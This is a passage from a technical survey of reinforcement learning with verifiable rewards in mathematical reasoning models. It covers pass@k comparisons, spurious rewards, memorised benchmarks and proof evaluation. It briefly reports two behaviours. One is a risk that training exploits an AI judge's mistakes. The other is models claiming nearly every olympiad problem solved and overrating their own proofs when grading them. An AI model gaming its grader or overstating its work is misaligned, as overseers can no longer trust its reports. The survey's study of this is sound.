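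This is an argument for keeping at least a small penalty, but many recipes drop it. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration, since the penalty also keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. DAPO's separate clipping limits are another way to preserve variety. With an upper limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 1% to only 1.2%, or from 50% to 60%. Raising only the upper limit lets rare tokens gain more probability.

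### Open recipes

DeepSeek's release prompted many similar projects. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes an outside researcher who called the model "quite influential". Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. Developers released the weights in 24 cases, but all or most of the training data in only 10.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, released in March 2025, was a fully open replication of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Magistral, from the French company Mistral, also relied on reinforcement learning alone. Most developers combined several methods. Olmo 3 Think has the most complete public record, with checkpoints and data from every stage. Its final training run took nearly four weeks on 220 processors, or more than 140,000 processor-hours. That is more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, although the two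 projects may have used different processors.

For smaller models, distillation can work better than reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

### Reinforcement learning on pre-training text

RLVR needs problems with known answers, which are scarcer than ordinary text. Some researchers have therefore tried to turn ordinary text into reinforcement learning problems. Since the text can stay the same while the objective changes, this also tests whether next-token prediction fell short because of its objective or its data.

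Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, had a model reason before predicting the next token. For example, given "Electric force grows with charge", it might consider several continuations before choosing one. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the text that followed and 0 otherwise. They trained on 4,428 competition problems with solutions, using only positions where a small model was uncertain about the next token, to avoid spending effort on predictable words.

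They started from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On the hardest positions, this model predicted the next token correctly 20.4% of the time without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, its accuracy was 1.4% before reinforcement learning and 23.8% afterwards.

The trained model also did better at solving problems, scoring 56.3% on 200 test questions, compared with 51.2% for the starting model. A short period of RLVR raised these scores to 58.3% and 52.7%. When the researchers instead trained the starting model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction, its score fell to 10.7%, and RLVR raised it only to 13.0%.

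The collapse is weak evidence that next-token prediction was the obstacle in ordinary pre-training. The starting model had learned to write long reasoning, and training it to reproduce short published solutions probably disrupted that habit. The gain of five points on 200 questions is also only about ten more correct answers.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, had models predict whole sentences instead of tokens. In one task, the model saw only the text before the missing sentence, and in the other it also saw the sentence after it. A second language model judged whether the prediction meant the same as the original. The text came from sources such as Wikipedia and research papers, and the researchers added selected questions and answers for mathematics.

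The method, called RLPT, needed a model that could follow instructions well enough to attempt the task, so the researchers first fine-tuned the base model. The table gives average single-attempt scores in per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | MATH subset | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.8 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.6 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLPT | 87.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
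| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | 89.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLPT and RLVR | 90.6 | 29.9 | 29.0 |

RLPT scored close to RLVR on both AIME exams, and combining the two methods scored slightly higher than RLVR alone. But most of the improvement over the base model came from the initial fine-tuning. On GPQA Diamond, RLPT raised the fine-tuned model's score from 31.3% to 39.4%. The added questions and answers make it hard to tell how much the model learned from ordinary text, and using a model as the judge brings back the risk that training will exploit the judge's mistakes.

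Both methods also require a lot of computation. Dong and colleagues sampled eight responses of up to about 8,000 tokens for each position in the text, so the model could write about 64,000 tokens to learn from a single prediction. Their 1,000 training steps covered about 256,000 predictions, whereas Olmo 3's pre-training covered trillions of tokens. Applying the method to a full pre-training corpus would be impractical without far shorter reasoning or a much stricter choice of positions.

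The objective and the data are also harder to separate than these experiments suggest. Published text usually leaves out the reasoning between statements. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for supplying that reasoning, while fine-tuning can teach the model from text that includes it, as R1-Dev3 showed. In both trials, next-token prediction had already given the model enough knowledge and fluency to make useful attempts.

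## Comparisons of the same model before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. The most direct test compares the same model before and after training. With one attempt per problem, the trained version nearly always scores higher. With hundreds of attempts, the base model often does as well, which suggests it could already solve the same problems. That conclusion depends on how the base model reached its correct answers, and on whether solving a problem once in 256 attempts counts as being able to solve it.

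### Base models catch up at large k

Yue and colleagues compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions trained using GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. The trained versions did better on all six mathematics tests when k, the number of answers sampled per problem, was small. The base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the undergraduate science problems from the Minerva study, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

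Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@k at large k if it makes some problems much easier and others slightly harder. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 30%. But the base model has the higher average pass@k from k = 14 onwards, and with 256 attempts at each problem it almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. After training, the model solved more problems on nearly every attempt, but there were also more problems it never solved.

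They tried several ways to prevent the loss. Raising the trained model's temperature until its responses were as varied as the base model's helped only slightly, as did training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8. A weak drift penalty, which in theory can preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, gave similar results. In every case, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

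To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the correct responses to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

They also measured how surprising the trained model's responses were to the base model, using perplexity:

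PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

A response has low perplexity when the base model gives its tokens high probabilities on average. For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's more typical responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning.

Perplexity is a weak test of this because it averages over every token. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on five choices, each of which the base model makes only 1% of the time. The model would make all five with a probability of one in ten billion, but they would raise the solution's perplexity by only about 2% compared with choices that are certain. A solution could therefore have low perplexity under the base model even if the model almost never produces it.

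By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, solved more problems than its base model at every k. Comparing pass@k can therefore show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and the reinforcement learning runs in this study did not expand it.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Large-k scores on the AIME can include many lucky answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They called the measure CoT-Pass@K:

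CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n−d, k) / C(n, k)

CoT-Pass@k uses the usual pass@k formula but replaces the number of correct answers with d, the number of attempts that have both a correct answer and sound reasoning. If 2 of 16 attempts reach the right answer but only one of them has sound reasoning, pass@4 is 0.45 and CoT-Pass@4 is 0.25.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. When only the final answers counted, the base model caught up as the number of attempts per problem increased, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. When the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on the MATH subset, and the trained model showed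 no improvement on the undergraduate science problems.

An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times. Wen and colleagues read some of the doubtful cases and agreed with its rejections. The judge had learned from long reasoning traces, so it may favour the explicit style that reinforcement learning encourages. Even so, the result makes it much less likely that the base model's reasoning was sound on every AIME problem it got right. Yue and colleagues checked too few problems to settle the question.

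Wen and colleagues also proved that rewarding only correct final answers can improve reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are sound, and that sound attempts give the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 10%. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts average 0.64 above that and flawed ones 0.16 below it, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common.

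The model stops improving on a problem once every attempt reaches the right answer. After 400 training steps, it answered most of its training problems correctly almost every time. But for the typical problem in this group, the judge found errors in about 30% of the solutions.

Programming problems are much harder to solve by luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, the same model after reinforcement learning. AceReason-Nemotron-7B had clearly higher pass@k on most of six editions of a programming test, even at large k. Yue and colleagues found the opposite with other programming models, so the result depends on how the developers trained the model.

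The length and variety of training may be part of the reason. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the model could explore much. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The difficulty of the training problems may matter too. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with word problems, pass@k rose only when the model could already solve the training problems occasionally.

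### Rewards unrelated to the answer

If reinforcement learning teaches mathematics, it should need a reward that depends on the mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with progressively worse rewards. The model scored 49.4% on the 500-problem MATH subset before this training. The table gives its gain under each reward, in percentage points.

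| What earned a reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, but training with them produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards raised the 2024 AIME score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, where the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

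The researchers traced part of the improvement to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code in its solution without being able to run it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards or the other uninformative rewards raised the share of these responses to about 90%.

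The change in habit probably explains only part of the gain. If accuracy on each kind of response had stayed the same, raising the share from 65% to 90% would have increased the score by only about 8 points. The model must also have improved within each kind of response, or become better at presenting its answers.

Random rewards can change a model because GRPO limits each update, which is called clipping. While a token's probability stays within the limits, random rewards push it up and down equally often. Above the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below the lower limit, it does the reverse.

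For a token with a probability of 0.5 and limits of 20%, the two effects roughly cancel. But if the token starts at 0.85, its upper limit would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability of 1. Only the upward correction can then apply, so the model becomes more likely to produce the tokens it already usually produced. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post on Interconnects by one of the co-authors, reports that tests with and without clipping supported this explanation.

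Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good. When Shao and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo 2 models with the same uninformative rewards, most scores stayed flat or fell. They then repeated two published methods, one that rewards agreement among a model's own answers and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve the others. Such results are therefore better evidence about Qwen2.5 than about the methods.

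### Memorised test problems

Qwen2.5 may also have seen the test problems before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of a problem and let them continue. One problem from the MATH subset is about how many positive integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question correctly and then gave the right answer, 7.

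The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete MATH problems. Its scores fell to nearly zero on tests published after its release, so its training data almost certainly included many of the older problems.

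Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 operations as a clean test. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, until its average reward exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. But long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways, so these results do not prove that memorisation explains the gains on MATH.

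Some of the gain also comes from the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when prompted in a chat format it had not yet learned. Wu and colleagues found that much of its apparent improvement only restored the score it could already reach with greedy decoding and no chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model reported to reason better after training should at least outperform its base model with few-shot prompting, which needs no training.

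By late 2026, researchers still disagreed about why random rewards improved Qwen models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations: clipping that strengthens code reasoning, memorised test problems, and the general strength of the model. The third is based on reports that random rewards also improved some models outside the Qwen family and that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's responses are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that this training switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

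*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how sensitive the effect is to earlier training. The study compared two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from only 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so the cause must lie in the models.

This weakens many findings from 2025 that rest on Qwen2.5 and older tests, including the large gains on the 2024 AIME that Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues reported after fine-tuning on small sets of solutions. Memorisation could also have helped Yue and colleagues' base models catch up at large k, because a model that has stored an answer will eventually produce it. Memorisation cannot explain their whole result, since Llama 3.1 8B also caught up. Experiments where researchers controlled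 the training data, such as those with generated word problems and chess, do not have this weakness.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Pass@k measures whether a model succeeds but not how its responses changed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the improvement from reinforcement learning by altering the base model's responses as it wrote them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated the 2022 or 2023 AIME. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

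Their main experiment ran both models at every token. If the two models had the same most probable next token, the base model sampled as usual. Otherwise, the text continued with the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, yet this hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On the MATH subset, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

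The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. Four per cent of a hybrid response is therefore still roughly 250 tokens. Each of these tokens becomes part of the text that the base model continues from, so a single one can change everything after it.

A problem from the 2025 AIME shows how one decision can change the answer. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), giving one family of 51 pairs and another of 67. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117, not 118. In the paper's example, the base model missed the overlap, while the trained model and the hybrid checked for it.

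Errors compound over a long solution, so training could also raise a score a lot by making each decision slightly more reliable.

Zhang and colleagues then tested several simpler explanations. The table gives percentages for the 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
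| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Hybrid | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. This fits Wang, Dravid and colleagues' finding that an opening word can lead a base model to use reasoning it learned from its training data. The hybrid's later choices added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Most of that came from the particular tokens the trained model chose, since using the base model's top choice at the same places added only 1.5 points.

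The trained model wrote "Wait" an average of 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting the word by rule more than halved the base model's score. Of the tokens borrowed in 38 successful hybrid responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or similar signs of reflection. This suggests that pausing at the right moment is what matters, and that counting words that suggest reflection is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

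They also tested whether training merely makes the base model's most likely responses even more likely. Power sampling does this by raising the probability of each whole response to a power, here the fourth, and rescaling the results. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would then have probabilities of 87%, 11% and 2%. On the MATH subset, power sampling raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. It brought no gain on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 AIME, the base model scored 13.8% with power sampling, which was higher than with ordinary sampling but almost the same as with greedy decoding.

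This is evidence against simple sharpening, but it is not conclusive. There are too many possible responses to list, so the method approximates the sharpened probabilities by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response. On the AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so the approximation may have worked poorly on long solutions.

### The hybrid at large k

The trained model lost its lead with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' study, but the hybrid did not. The table shows pass@k in per cent on the same 120 problems.

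| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

For the smaller model, the hybrid's lead of 6.1 points over the trained model at k = 256 is statistically significant. Its lead of 5.9 points over the base model is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7. Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each whole response gave only 61.5%, even with the same pass@1 as the hybrid, so the hybrid's advantage came from combining the models within a response.

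The trained model's good decisions can evidently be separated, at least partly, from its loss of variety. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. A trained model can therefore fall behind at large k even if it has learned choices that would help solve more problems.

These scores count only final answers, and random guessing would score about 23% at k = 256. The hybrid's results also don't prove that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never write. The hybrid needs more compute per attempt, because both models run at every token.

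### Changes inside the models

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for new abilities inside the network itself by comparing which attention heads mattered before and after training. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To identify the heads that mattered, they estimated how much each connection between the network's components affected its output.

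Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions brought many new attention heads into use. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until training ended. GRPO brought in only a few, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues see GRPO as a search for small, effective changes to abilities the model already has. They cite a 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, as do Zhang and colleagues, for the related finding that reinforcement learning makes sparse changes to a model.

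Disabling some of the new attention heads had mixed effects. In DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, it lowered the 2025 AIME score from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the 2024 AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%. These differences amount to three or four questions out of 30, so they do not establish what the heads do.

Changing a single token made a large difference to Qwen3-4B-Base, and a small change inside a network could do the same at every step of a solution. A precise count of changed heads or parameters would therefore not settle the dispute. Finding out what the model gained requires testing its behaviour, though such counts can show where training acted.

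### When correct behaviour starts too rare

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears during training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for about 40 steps, and then learned to produce it reliably. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned. Reinforcement learning was quick when a model had first been fine-tuned on the quotation, and failed when the model had been fine-tuned to avoid it.

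In theory, coverage matters in this way, but 0.5% is not a general threshold. The two models differ in size and generation, and the result also depends on the number of attempts. A group of 16 attempts has a 43% chance of containing at least one success if the model's initial success rate is 3.5%, and an 8% chance if it is 0.5%. With more attempts or longer training, the smaller model might have learned too.

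A more informative reward can also help. Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that resembled the quotation. For the AIME problem with the two overlapping families, they gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution. They conclude that with such rewards a model can learn behaviour it almost never showed before, so the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve mainly when the reward is all or nothing. However, designing a reliable reward is far easier for one known solution than for thousands of problems.

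In Qu (2026), *Primitives and Paths*, the prediction of what training will achieve rests on two measurements of the base model. One is how often it produces complete solutions, and the other is how reliably it carries out the individual steps when it doesn't have to combine them. The framework predicts three outcomes:

- If the model already has both, reinforcement learning should raise pass@1 a lot and large-k scores only a little.
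- If it has the steps but rarely produces complete solutions, both scores can rise, provided that training finds some successes.
- If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs more mid-training or fine-tuning first.

This could explain why studies disagree. Yue and colleagues' models would belong to the first group, and the models in Yuan and colleagues' experiments that learned to combine functions would belong to the second. In synthetic tests with three small models, Qu found that some checkpoints could carry out every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of fine-tuning on combined steps was enough to make reinforcement learning effective. Applying the framework to real mathematics will be harder, because a problem can have several solutions that divide into different steps.

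### Possible solutions and reliable ones

Qu treats the ability to produce a solution as a matter of degree. A model that solves a problem once in five attempts and one that solves it once in 100,000 can both produce the solution, but only the first is much use to someone who needs an answer or to a developer who wants to train the model further.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the smaller base model and its trained version solve almost the same share of AIME problems at k = 256. But a user who doesn't know the answers cannot tell which of the 256 attempts is right. Submitting the base model's most common answer among 16 attempts gives an average score of 16.7% over the four exams, lower than the trained model's 19.3% with a single attempt.

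The range of the base model's attempts matters much more when software, such as a proof assistant, can check whether a solution is correct. A model with more varied attempts may then be more useful than one with a higher pass@1.

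## Generalisation within mathematics: altered, new and proof problems

A rising score on a mathematics test can mean that a model has become better at mathematics or more familiar with the test. Memorisation inflated some Qwen models' scores on older problems. To test how far these gains generalise, researchers alter known problems, use problems written after a model's training ended, or ask for proofs instead of final answers.

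In 2024 and early 2025, models often did much worse on such tests. The leading models of 2026 do well on new problems and write nearly perfect olympiad proofs. It is less clear how much of this came from rewarding final answers. In experiments with small models, this training helped mostly with problems close to those in the training set.

### Altered problems

A model that has learned a method should be able to use it when the names and numbers change. An altered version of the GSM8K problem about Beth's cookies might have Omar bake six batches of three dozen cookies and share them among 18 people, so each person gets 12. It might also add the irrelevant detail that five of the cookies are smaller than the rest.

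In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, which consistently did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main test with 20 of those models. They took into account that versions of the same problem are not independent, and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals. Accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight, so arithmetic probably explains part of the original result.

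Errors in the altered problems can also exaggerate a drop. *ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) changed only the numbers, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 75.7% on GSM8K and from 84.3% to 50.8% on MATH. But GPT-4o wrote the programs that calculated the new answers, and human experts found errors in 8 of 100 GSM8K cases and 17 of 100 MATH cases. If the model's answers never matched the incorrect reference answers, these errors would account for about 40% of each drop.

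Newer models are less affected by changes to easy problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic, where a single added clause had cut accuracy by up to 65%. The stronger models handled most changes in format and wording, and only GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed when the problems included irrelevant context. However, some newer models may have trained on the altered problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) notes that GSM-Symbolic was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training data cutoff.

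The drops were also small on much harder problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), altering olympiad problems lowered Grok 4's score from 75.0% to 73.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 71.7% to 68.2% and o4-mini's from 71.4% to 67.9%. All three models lost the most in combinatorics, about 5 to 6 points. In number theory, two of them did slightly better on the altered problems.

A small average drop can hide particular changes that cause a model to fail. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report that variants of olympiad problems can systematically mislead strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. One of their templates is a geometry problem in which a triangle's side lengths can change. With AB = 2, the answer is 822 when BC = 5 and CA = 6, and 329 when BC = 6 and CA = 7.

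*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes how the challenge labels a model's success on a problem. For each problem that the model always solves, the challenge measures the model's accuracy on up to seven kinds of rewrite and uses the largest drop. A drop of 10 points or less counts as robust, and one of 25 points or more as spurious. Using the largest drop makes the label sensitive to chance. A model that was right 95% of the time on all seven kinds, with eight attempts at each, would still fail at least twice on some kind about a third of the time, and its success would count as spurious.

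*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing a problem's numbers can also change the mathematics. The triangle template, for example, works only if CA is longer than BC and BC is more than twice AB. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, and scores fell by an average of 21.7% in relative terms. Even GPT-5 did worse, but the drop is weak evidence of memorisation because a model that had memorised nothing would also do worse on harder problems.

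### Problems written after training

New competition papers avoid this difficulty, because experts write the problems and a model cannot have memorised the answers. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* discusses a 2025 AIME problem in which the solver must find where, in the fourth quadrant, the parabola y = x² − 4 meets a copy of itself rotated 60° anticlockwise about the origin.

Models usually apply the rotation formula, substitute one equation into the other and solve the resulting fourth-degree equation. A shorter solution uses the parabola's symmetry. The rotated curve is also the reflection of the original in the line y = −√3x, so the curves meet where x² − 4 = −√3x, at x = (√19 − √3)/2. The models' method is reliable but standard, so a new problem tests whether a model can apply what it knows to an unseen case, but not necessarily whether it can find a new idea.

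The best models now solve nearly all such problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The researchers run MathArena, which tests models on recent problems. It has replaced school competitions with questions from new research papers, such as finding the exact value of a quantity that a paper has just determined. Models can run code but have no internet access.

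On MathArena, a model's scores on questions from before its release are almost always very consistent with its scores on questions from after it. This is good evidence that memorised answers do not explain the leading models' results. The table shows recent percentage scores on the research questions.

| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
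| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |

Each month has only about 50 questions, and some months may be harder than others, so changes of a few points mean little. Even Kimi's 18-point fall from September to October is less than two standard errors.

Using a language model to select and write the questions could favour some models, even though a person then checks the questions. But across 28 models, the scores have a correlation of 0.95 with those on the hardest level of FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts.

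In 2025, when models failed on the hardest competition problems, they could often solve the same problem on another attempt. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored 78% on the 15 harder HMMT problems but solved 14 of them at least once.

### Proofs

Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for all positive integers k such that

(1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ C(n, i)ᵏ, summed from i = 0 to n,

is an integer for every positive integer n. Trying n = 2 gives (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, which is an integer only if k is even. A model could guess from this that the answer is all even numbers, and the guess would be right. To earn full marks, it must prove that every even k works for every n.

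In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models four attempts at each of the six problems. Two experts marked each solution out of seven. Seven of the models averaged 2 points or less out of 42, including the original DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven models earned full marks. A version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the competition scored highest, with 12.6 points (30%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 (about 25%).

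Some mistakes looked like habits from training on final answers. Models often extended a pattern from small cases to all cases without proving it, which is often enough to get a numerical answer right. On problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition but put only 2 in its answer box. Models also presented nearly every problem as solved.

The low scores reflect harder problems as well as the switch to proofs. On Epoch AI's ten-point difficulty scale, AIME problems rate 2 to 6 and USAMO problems 7 to 9. A fairer test would ask for proofs of AIME answers that the models already get right.

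Scores rose quickly over the following year, though the graders differed. The table gives results reported by Petrov and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Dekoninck and colleagues.

| Competition | System | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 30% | Independent experts |
| USAMO, March 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 62% | Its developer, xAI |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | Grok 4 | 12%, or 21% with a different prompt | Independent experts |
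| Putnam, December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with a system for checking its proofs | 86% | Official graders, who knew that AI wrote the proofs |
| USAMO, March 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | Three language models, then human reviewers |

The Putnam score would have placed the system among the top three human participants. On the 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, close to GPT-5.5's score. Models from other developers scored much lower, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%.

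Better proofs may not have come from training on final answers. The Putnam system used methods from DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek had trained with rewards from a proof grader. The developers of closed models disclose too little to show whether they did the same. Prompting also mattered. In the July 2025 test, most of Grok 4's initial responses gave an answer without justification, and a short prompt from its training produced longer responses.

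Automatic graders made large errors in 2025. The experts gave o3-mini an average of 0.9 points out of 42, but o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5. By 2026 a panel of three models came within a point of the final human-reviewed scores for three tested models, but Gemini and Claude still overrated their own proofs by 11 to 12 points when they graded alone. The human reviewers were not fully independent of the panel, because on the two geometry problems they mainly checked faults it had found.

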